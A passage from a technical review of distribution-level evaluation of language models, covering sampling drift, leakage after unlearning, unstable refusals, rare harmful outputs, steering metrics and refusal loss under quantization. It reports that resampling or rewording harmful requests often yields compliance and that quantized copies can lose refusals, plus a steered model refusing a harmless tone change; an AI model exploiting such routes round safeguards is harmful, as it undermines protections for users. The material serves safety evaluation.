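Sampled text can also get worse as it goes on. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's entropy per token on text it generates with its loss per token on human text. The two are equal if the model's uncertainty is right on average. The study used base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was given the first 128 tokens of an article, a story or a program and continued it in samples of up to 1,024 tokens.

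The loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly on the human continuations, while entropy on the models' own continuations started near the loss and then kept rising. Teacher forcing on human text would not have shown this rise.

The likely cause is that errors accumulate. The sampler occasionally draws a rare token, the model has little experience of what follows it, and the next distribution is flatter, which makes another rare token more likely. Cao and colleagues modelled this by assuming that any token seen only once in training derails the text. If a token's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α, the chance of drawing such a token falls with the number of training tokens m as

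m^(1/α − 1)

In prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. In the program code studied, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is about −0.33. The measured exponents for model size were similar, at about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. A model ten times as large would therefore reduce the gap between entropy and loss by about 11% for prose and by half for code.

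Flattening the distribution, as Change 1 does, would presumably speed up the drift by making rare tokens more common, but the experiments did not include compressed models.

Lower temperatures and truncation reduce the drift, and so does instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. All three make the model worse at predicting human text, so it covers less of what people write. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy ended up too low. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts rather than individual tokens could avoid making predictions worse, but it requires a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues prove that a more tractable correction exists, based on predicting how much entropy will follow each candidate token, but they consider it impractical.

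### Which decoding rules let the tail through

The decoding rule determines whether a change among the unlikely tokens affects the generated text. Over 100 independent draws from P, the chance of seeing E at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Change 1 raises E's probability to 5.1% and the chance of seeing it at least once to 99.5%. Greedy output never contains E, and it stays the same under any rank-preserving change, as proved earlier.

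| Decoding rule | Candidates in P | Candidates after Change 1 | Chance of E in 100 draws, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A | A | 0%, 0% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 0%, 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | 0%, 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | A, B, C | all five | 0%, 99.5% |
| No truncation | all five | all five | 63%, 99.5% |

With top-k, the amount of probability moved falls from 0.154 to 0.096. Top-p at 0.9 raises it slightly, from 0.154 to 0.161, because D goes from 0% to 11% of draws. At 0.95, the value Google lists for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the four most likely tokens add up to only 94.85% after Change 1, so E can also be drawn.

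With a vocabulary of realistic size, a top-k of 20 or 64 removes most of the tail regardless of the top-p setting. An intervention could therefore be harmless in a product that truncates tightly but noticeable in one that samples from the full distribution.

### Information that returns after unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular information from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text, while leaving its other abilities intact. Evaluators usually question the model about the information and score its greedy answer. A model can pass even if the correct token has only dropped from most probable to second most probable.

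Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead sampled many answers to each question and calculated an upper limit on the probability of a leak. If S of n answers leak, then with confidence 1 − α

p ≤ B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, p is below 0.29% with 95% confidence. A single clean answer shows only that p is below 95%.

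Researchers tested a version of Llama 2 that another group had trained to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the knowledge seemed to be gone, but some sampled answers were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%. The actual rates may be lower.

They also used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, some of whom the model must forget. On one question, pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but clearly different distributions over 1,024 sampled answers. For two methods, the average sampled answer leaked as much as the greedy one, but individual answers varied widely, so a greedy score can match the average without showing how much the worst answers leak.

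Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the worst answer directly. If S₁ to S_k are the leakage scores of k sampled answers,

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

When each answer either leaks or does not, with probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it, they sample n = 200 answers, count the c that leak, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 10 of the 200 answers leak, leak@1 is 5% and leak@10 is 41%.

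The next table gives their TOFU results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with answers sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The retrained model was not trained on the authors to be forgotten. GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO are earlier unlearning methods, and RULE-GradDiff is a new method that repeatedly samples leaking answers and trains the model against them.

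| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But even the retrained model, which never saw the answers, reaches 62.2%, presumably because 128 guesses at an author's genre or birthplace will often include the right one. GradDiff and NPO leak more than the retrained model, so they do leave some information behind, but BLUR-NPO leaks less than it at every k. RULE-GradDiff scores so far below the retrained model that it may have learned to avoid the correct answers rather than forgotten them. Matching the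 retrained model is a more sensible target, and a distilled model in *Divergence Decoding* (2026) achieves this on TOFU.

The same problem appears on MUSE-News, a benchmark based on news articles. One question asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. The NPO model's greedy answer was irrelevant text, but the worst of 64 sampled answers contained the correct number, 669. The worst of 64 answers from the retrained model also contained it.

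The chance of a leak rises quickly with repeated sampling because, once the sampler draws the first token of the forgotten answer, the model often assigns very high probability to the rest. If that first token has a probability of 2% and the rest is almost certain to follow, 128 samples have a 92% chance of revealing the whole answer at least once.

Truncation had more effect than temperature in these tests. With a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly increased with k, even at a temperature of 1. A top-p of 0.2 is close to greedy decoding because it keeps only the top token whenever that token has at least 20% of the probability. Without truncation, leakage increased with k even at a temperature of 0.2.

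A low score can also come from a broken model. On the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, a Zephyr-7B model trained with NPO scored 26% at every k, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When it had to answer in its own words, it produced gibberish.

Researchers have only partly adopted sampling. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses leak@k with 200 samples and k = 64, and *STaR* (2026) introduces a score for how consistently a model withholds information under different decoding rules. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still scores greedy answers on TOFU and MUSE because those benchmarks define their metrics that way.

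### Refusals that change from run to run

Safety tests often send each harmful prompt to a model only once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 such prompts to four models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures and no truncation. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five replies did not all receive the same label.

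| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

At temperature 0, decoding is greedy, so the seed should make no difference. Yet Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B to only 17.6%. Some of the variation probably comes from imprecise arithmetic on the graphics processors.

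The judge also added variation to the labels, because it sampled them at a temperature of 1. Larsen isolated this error by looking only at prompts with five identical replies, where any difference in the labels must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen2.5.

The judge's inconsistency therefore accounts for at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 unstable prompts at temperature 0. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81, compared with one or two of Llama's 45. So the temperature-0 figure for Qwen2.5 is poor evidence that the model's refusals change. The increase with temperature is more convincing because the judge's settings stayed the same throughout.

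Much of the instability is also milder than a switch from refusal to compliance. Across all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of prompts received more than one label. Counting partial answers as refusals reduces this to 11.4%, so for more than half of these prompts, the responses varied only between refusals and partial answers. The average compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, so the models would have seemed safer there judging by the average alone, even though their labels were less stable than at temperature 0.

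For Llama, a single reply matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A model's replies can also differ from those of its 8-bit copy, so comparing the two requires repeated runs to account for variation between runs. But the majority label is the wrong target if a user can ask again. At least one of 20 replies complied for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, and among these the median expected number of attempts to get a compliant reply was two. A sample of 20 replies will usually miss behavior that occurs much less than 5% of the time.

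### Estimating very rare outputs

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for rarer failures by sampling 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, at a temperature of 1 and without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests for which a judge model found at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
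|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models with the same greedy score can therefore differ in the tail, as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B do. Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Qwen2.5-7B under greedy decoding, but the gap is much wider under sampling.

Judge error matters even more at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply as harmful for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced a harmful reply. The result for Olmo-3 suggests that the actual error rate is at most about one in 50,000 on that model's replies, but it could be higher for models that write differently.

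Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws replies from a helper model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of writing reply x, q(x) the helper's, and h(x) equal 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. From k replies x₁ to x_k written by the helper, the estimated probability that the original model responds harmfully is

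(1/k) Σ_i h(x_i) · p(x_i) / q(x_i)

The ratio reduces the weight of replies that the helper produces more often than the original does. The estimate is exactly right on average, provided the helper can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 replies and the helper once in 10. A sample of 500 replies from the original has only a 5% chance of including a harmful one, while 500 from the helper would include about 50. If each of those 50 had a weight of 0.001, the estimated rate for the original would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

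In practice the weights vary, which makes the estimate noisier. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The comparison with direct sampling is weakest for the rarest failures, because an event with that probability has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 direct samples.

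The method requires the probability of every token in the reply under both models, so a ranking of the tokens is not enough. The result also applies to only one wording of a request. When the researchers had another model rephrase the requests, the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

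### Survey answers with too little variation

Researchers also use language models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a survey question, and treat each reply as a draw from the answers such people would give. Probability in the tail was a danger in the tests of unlearning and refusal, but here the problem is that the replies vary too little.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using 100 simulated people per question. The average total variation distance between the pooled answers and Pew's results was 0.46. When they asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, the answer was the same every time in 57% of the person-question combinations they tested.

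Raising the temperature does little to help. In separate tests with target distributions stated in the prompt, the top two options were sometimes more than 14 nats apart. Turning a 14-nat gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2, which leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1.

Changing the prompt worked better. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description, which reduced total variation from 0.46 to 0.36. On 20 questions examined more closely, these changes raised the entropy of each simulated person's answers by 0.42 nats on average. Questions with larger increases improved more, with each additional nat predicting a total variation 0.27 lower (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). Raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.07 nats but brought a similar improvement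 per nat.

Almost any added spread would bring such concentrated answers closer to a real population's, so the correlation does not prove that the model reproduces actual disagreement. There is some evidence that it does, because the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans followed the gap in Pew's data more closely after the change. The correlation across questions rose from 0.57 to 0.68.

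Asking the model once for the percentage of people who would choose each option gave a total variation of only 0.22. These percentages therefore matched the population's distribution far more accurately than answers sampled one at a time.

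## Activation patching and steering: logit differences against generated text

Sampling many replies can show how often a model does something, but not which parts of the network are responsible. To find those parts, researchers use activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They may have to repeat this for hundreds of components, so they usually measure the effect on a single next token. Many studies of steering also measure one token, although steering is supposed to change whole replies.

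### How activation patching works

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every layer or attention head shows which ones matter.

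Ablation is less specific than patching because zeroing a component removes everything it contributes, such as the information that the text is in English. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching changes the landmark and leaves the rest in place.

Patching can run in either direction between a clean prompt, which leads to the answer under study, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. If either of two attention heads could supply the answer alone, corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. The test of necessity therefore detects neither head, while the test of sufficiency detects both. If the model needs the two heads together, the results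 are reversed.

### Logit difference

Researchers often score a patch by the logit difference between the right answer a and a wrong answer b:

LD(a, b) = z_a − z_b = ln P(a) − ln P(b)

The two forms are equal because the softmax denominator cancels, so the logit difference depends only on the odds between a and b.

In the running example, suppose D is the right answer and E the wrong one, and a patch raises D's logit by 1 and lowers E's by 1. The distribution becomes (0.471, 0.282, 0.141, 0.102, 0.003). The odds of D against E rise from 4:1 to about 30:1, yet every token keeps its rank and greedy decoding still produces A.

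| | Patch | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, D against E | 1.39 → 3.39 | 1.39 → 1.39 |
| Top-1 token | A, as before | B instead of A |
| Total variation | 0.062 | 0.110 |
| KL divergence, nats | 0.0305 | 0.0305 |

The two KL values match by coincidence. Change 2 replaces the top-1 token but does not change the logit difference between D and E, while the patch more than doubles that difference and keeps the same top-1 token.

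Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the logit difference so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means fully restored:

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 after the patch. The patch has restored 3/8 of the difference, but "Rome" still has the higher logit, so a metric that only checks which answer ranks first would show no effect.

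The main argument for logit difference is that it is the sum of contributions from the model's components. Since logits are inner products with the hidden vector h, LD(a, b) = ⟨h, u_a − u_b⟩, and h is the sum of the components' outputs, so each output adds its own amount to the logit difference. This is exact only if the final normalization stays fixed, which it doesn't for the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. Probabilities aren't additive in this way. Raising a token's logit by 2 can take its probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 27% to about 73%.

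### How the metric changes the conclusion

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of metric affects which parts of a model appear important. In one experiment, they examined the hypothesis that models retrieve facts while processing the last token of the subject's name (the last piece of "Eiffel Tower", for example). They patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, which process each token's hidden state separately, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They divided the total effect at the last token of the name by the total effect at its middle tokens.

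| How the prompt was corrupted | Ratio, probability | Ratio, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A similar subject replaced the original | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Probability supports the hypothesis in both rows. Logit difference gives it little support in the first row and favours the middle tokens in the second.

Another experiment used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found two attention heads that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability detected only one. "Mary" had an average probability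 of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names instead, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.0005, and probability detected neither head, while logit difference could still detect them.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that the choice of metric can also change which layer seems decisive. They patched GPT-2 Medium on a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, but logit difference rose only modestly there.

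| Metric | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Shows partial effects; ignores components that raise both answers equally | Can rise because the wrong answer got worse |
| Log-probability of the right answer | Measures it against every alternative | Barely rises once the answer is likely; includes components that raise both answers |
| Probability of the right answer | Continuous; general damage doesn't raise it | Depends heavily on the starting point |
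| Rank or accuracy | Measures whether the model gets the answer right, which suits a final check | Ignores changes that cross no threshold; may give one component all the credit |
| KL divergence | Covers the whole distribution and counts helpful and harmful changes alike | Includes changes unrelated to the task |

Logit difference can make a patch that breaks the model look partly successful. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a patch that made every token equally likely would bring it to 0 and so appear to have restored half of the right behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

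Rank is especially likely to miss the effect of disabling a head when backup heads take over its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the backup makes up for about 70% of the loss. The remaining 30% is visible in the logit difference but may be too small to change the top-1 token. Large changes in rank can also mislead. Young's edits moved tokens up thousands of places, but none of those tokens appeared in the text.

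Both papers prefer logit difference for locating components, though Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since this costs little. Newer work has extended the idea from two tokens to two groups. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who try to make Hindi or Spanish a model's default language, define

Δ = ln Σ_{v in Hindi} P(v) − ln Σ_{v not in Hindi} P(v)

Every token now belongs to one group or the other, so probability that moves to a third option is still counted. But the result depends on how the researcher assigns tokens such as digits, punctuation and names.

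### Steering scored by answer letters

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the difference-in-averages method of steering described earlier, with answers to multiple-choice questions as its examples of a trait. Researchers often evaluate the resulting direction on more multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the letter that matches the trait. Some rescale the two letters' probabilities to sum to one, which gives

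score = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−LD))

This score is only the logit difference on another scale. If D and E were the two letters in the patch example, the score would rise from 80% to 97%, although the model would produce one of them only 11% of the time. A well-designed prompt gives the two letters nearly all the probability, but the score doesn't show whether a prompt has done so.

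In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) warned that steering that succeeds on multiple-choice answer letters may not carry over to written replies. They used CAA to make Llama 2 7B Chat more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept changes from its developers. Asked to authorise a more formal tone, the steered model chose "Yes" when given two options. When given no options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

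Their other example shows that a single greedy reply can also mislead. They steered the model towards short-term rewards and asked whether it would prefer a new car now or a better one in a year. The prompt ended with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The greedy reply continued with "latter", meaning the better car in a year, so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "immediate", "shorter" and "short" together had 0.55. Without steering, none of the ten most likely tokens was clearly impatient. A sampled reply from the steered model would therefore have started with an impatient word more than half the time.

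*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether steering changes a model's judgment or only its preference for a letter. The researchers built CAA directions from questions about whether behaviour in a given setting is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They then changed what the letters meant but kept the directions the same. A direction that had pushed towards "expected" could now push towards either the new letter for "expected" or the old one, C. The table shows the change in log-probability difference, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random directions of equal length.

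| Meanings of A, B, C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The shift towards the letter stayed large throughout. In the last two rows, where every letter has a new meaning, steering moved the models slightly away from the intended answer. The original test gave a shift of 4.63 but could not have shown this, because the letter and the meaning coincided.

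Gao and colleagues found that a component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length, chosen because it strongly affects the letters' logits, kept 96.3% of the shift towards the letter. When they built the direction from activations recorded before the model had processed the answer options, that shift almost disappeared.

The problem doesn't affect every model and task. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, an answer's meaning had a larger effect than its letter under all five new assignments of letters. A further test on the original dataset also varied the symbols and the order of the options, and there Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than letters. Researchers therefore need to check each combination of model and task, which they can do by relabelling the answers.

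### From answer letters to written replies

Gao and colleagues also tested published CAA directions for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13B-Chat on open-ended questions. Three models judged 918 replies, and their scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 180. Raj ran a similar test in *How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026), steering four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters both towards and away from each trait. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 4.

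| Trait | Gao: answer letters | Gao: replies | Raj: steered away | Raj: unsteered | Raj: steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −0.48 | +1.11 | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | large gain | −0.13 | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | gain | +1.60 | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is the clearest success in written replies, although the answer letters in Gao and colleagues' test showed the opposite effect. Refusal appeared to increase greatly when measured by answer letters, but neither study found more of it in the written replies. Gao and colleagues' estimate has a 95% confidence interval of −0.54 to 0.18.

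In Raj's results, hallucination rose by the same amount whichever way he steered. That looks more like general disruption than control of a trait, and it makes the gain of 1.60 in the other study harder to interpret. Steering both ways is an easy check, because a direction that controls a trait should lower it when reversed.

Noise in the multiple-choice scores can't explain why Raj's steering transferred so unevenly. Those scores rose by an average of 0.125 on the questions he used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new ones. The open-ended results are less certain, since he used only 24 prompts per trait and didn't compare the judge with human raters. He also excluded 12 of 288 sets of replies, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one reply in each never ended.

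Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that two ways of scoring can favour different models. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite to stick to the facts when a user is wrong. Each of 64 facts had one prompt from a mistaken user and one from a user who was right. When the researchers scored ready-made answers, steering helped both models resist mistaken users. But it lowered DeepSeek's score for the correct answer when the user was right, as if the model had learned to contradict people.

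Three people then rated short replies the models had written themselves. DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to mistaken users, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen, which had looked better on the ready-made answers, improved by less than 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Even in multiple choice, a shift towards the correct answer may not make the model choose it more often. On 1,024 new questions, steering widened Qwen's average margin in favour of the correct answer by 0.37, but Luo and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy.

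### Comparing directions at equal KL

A strong enough push in almost any direction will change a model's answers. To show that a particular direction matters, researchers compare it with random ones, which is fair only if all of them disturb the model equally. Luo and colleagues match the directions by KL divergence on text unrelated to the trait, rather than by length, because a model may be much more sensitive to one direction than to another.

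For a small push of strength c along a direction v, they use the approximation

KL ≈ ½c² · vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the next-token distribution responds to changes in each direction. KL again grows with the square of the change, but the effect on the trait grows only in proportion to it. Suppose two directions, X and Y, both have strength 4. X raises the trait score by 2.0 with a KL of 0.10, and Y raises it by 3.0 with a KL of 0.40. Y looks better, but bringing its KL down to 0.10 means halving its strength, which reduces its effect to about 1.5.

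The researchers adjust each direction's strength until its average KL reaches a fixed target, then measure the trait. Luo and colleagues set the target at 0.09 to 0.11 nats per token over 16 tokens. This is a substantial disturbance, since a KL of 0.10 in Felicio's compressed models corresponded to roughly 4 to 18% of top-1 tokens changing, although the relationship may differ for steering.

At this KL, the CAA direction for Qwen3-14B raised the logit difference in favour of the truthful answer by 4.23. None of 320 random directions matched it, but their average effect was 1.12, or 26.5% of the CAA effect. Random directions are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so a purely proportional effect would average about zero. The positive average suggests that disruption alone made the model less sycophantic on this measure. Disruption probably explains little of the CAA effect, because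 reversing the CAA direction lowered the logit difference by 3.90, nearly as much as the original raised it.

A direction can beat random directions without being the only one that works, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to the CAA direction, with cosines close to 0. Luo and colleagues also tested directions partly aligned with it. Those with a cosine of about 0.3 averaged 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 averaged 91%. These results are better evidence for a broad region of useful directions than for a single direction that represents truthfulness.

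Raj used the same kind of control on seven traits and found that random directions had almost no effect on average. This may be compatible with Luo and colleagues' result. Raj steered both towards and away from each trait and counted movement in the intended direction, so a general shift would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, and these would tend to cancel in the average. Luo and colleagues measured one trait in one direction, so such a shift would not cancel.

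Researchers can also match KL to compare different ways of constructing a direction. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations also steers best. They tested a range of directions between that of a statistical classifier and the difference in averages that CAA uses. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was either the difference in averages or closer to it than the best detection direction was. They caution that two directions with equal KL on neutral text may still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

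### Ruling out a general flattening

Two interventions with equal KL can flatten the distribution by different amounts, and flattening can look like steering. Suppose D and E are Hindi tokens and the other three are English. Change 1, which only raises the temperature, increases Hindi's share from 5% to 15%. Someone who measured only that share might conclude that the intervention had steered the model towards Hindi.

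An entropy-matched control can rule out flattening as the only cause of a rise in Hindi's share. The researcher finds the temperature that raises entropy as much as the intervention does, then compares Hindi's share under each. If an intervention raised the logits of D and E by 1.85 each, entropy would rise to 1.43 nats, the same as in Change 1, but Hindi's share would be 25%, ten percentage points more than flattening alone would produce.

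Saha and colleagues propose this control for the first few tokens of a reply, along with a second control that makes random changes to the activations with the same KL as the intervention. A language-specific intervention should increase the use of Hindi more than either control does. They also check whether an edit meant to promote Hindi promotes Spanish as well, which would suggest that it mainly suppresses English. Their paper is more useful for this design than for its results, because it describes the numbers in one of its extended tables as "illustrative placeholders".

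### Measuring side effects

Perplexity on neutral text is a common measure of side effects, but similar increases can have different causes. On text sampled from P, Change 1 raises log-perplexity by 0.08, and exchanging the probabilities of A and B raises it by 0.10. Only Change 1 raises entropy, and only the exchange replaces the top-1 token. Reporting top-1 agreement and the entropy shift alongside perplexity therefore helps to distinguish an output distribution that has become more uncertain from one that now ranks a different token first.

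None of the three replaces a test of what the model can do. Raj chose steering strengths that seemed to lower accuracy by no more than three percentage points on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. At those strengths, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, with larger increases for stronger steering. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each test used only 64 problems, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but the average suggests that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to longer reasoning.

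Some side effects appear only in full replies. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tracked both the length and the log-perplexity of replies in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. One method of steering a model towards compassion increased the average reply from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. Two other methods did not make replies longer than the baseline.

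Steering towards a harmless trait can also weaken a model's refusals. When this happens, the divergence is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, so it may have little effect on an average over the whole reply.

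## Refusal in quantized models

Quantization can also change how often a model refuses while barely affecting averages over ordinary text. The first few words of a reply largely determine whether a chat model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful requests to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Even base models, which have no safety training, mostly stopped complying when given such an opening. The Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". On a set of harmful answers, the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model was much higher at the first few tokens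 than at later ones.

Suppose the first token of a reply begins a refusal with probability 0.6 and an answer with probability 0.4, and quantization reverses the two. With greedy decoding, the model now answers a request it used to refuse. The KL divergence at that position is 0.081 nats. If nothing else changes in a 300-token reply, the average over the reply is 0.00027 nats. If only one text in a hundred contains such a request, the average over all the texts is about 0.000003 nats, below the 0.00045 for Yang and colleagues' 8-bit GPTQ copy. Wikipedia text, which llama.cpp's measurements usually use, has no position where a model either refuses or answers a request.

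Measuring KL at each token position in replies to harmful requests avoids this dilution. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to consider safety as they think, compares its models with their base models in this way. KL stayed high throughout the replies to safety prompts and very low in replies to general ones, so measuring only the opening tokens can miss some of the divergence. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before committing to a decision. The divergence caused by safety training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the token that states the decision.

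### Refusal losses that quality scores miss

Many developers check a quantized copy's quality first and test its safety later, if at all. Kadadekar (2026) examined this practice in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, using 51 combinations of model and format. The six models have about 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the formats are AWQ, GPTQ and several versions of GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which estimates how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference text.

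Kadadekar calls a copy a hidden danger if its quality score improved, or fell by no more than two points, while its refusals fell by at least ten points. Nine copies met this definition.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
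| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
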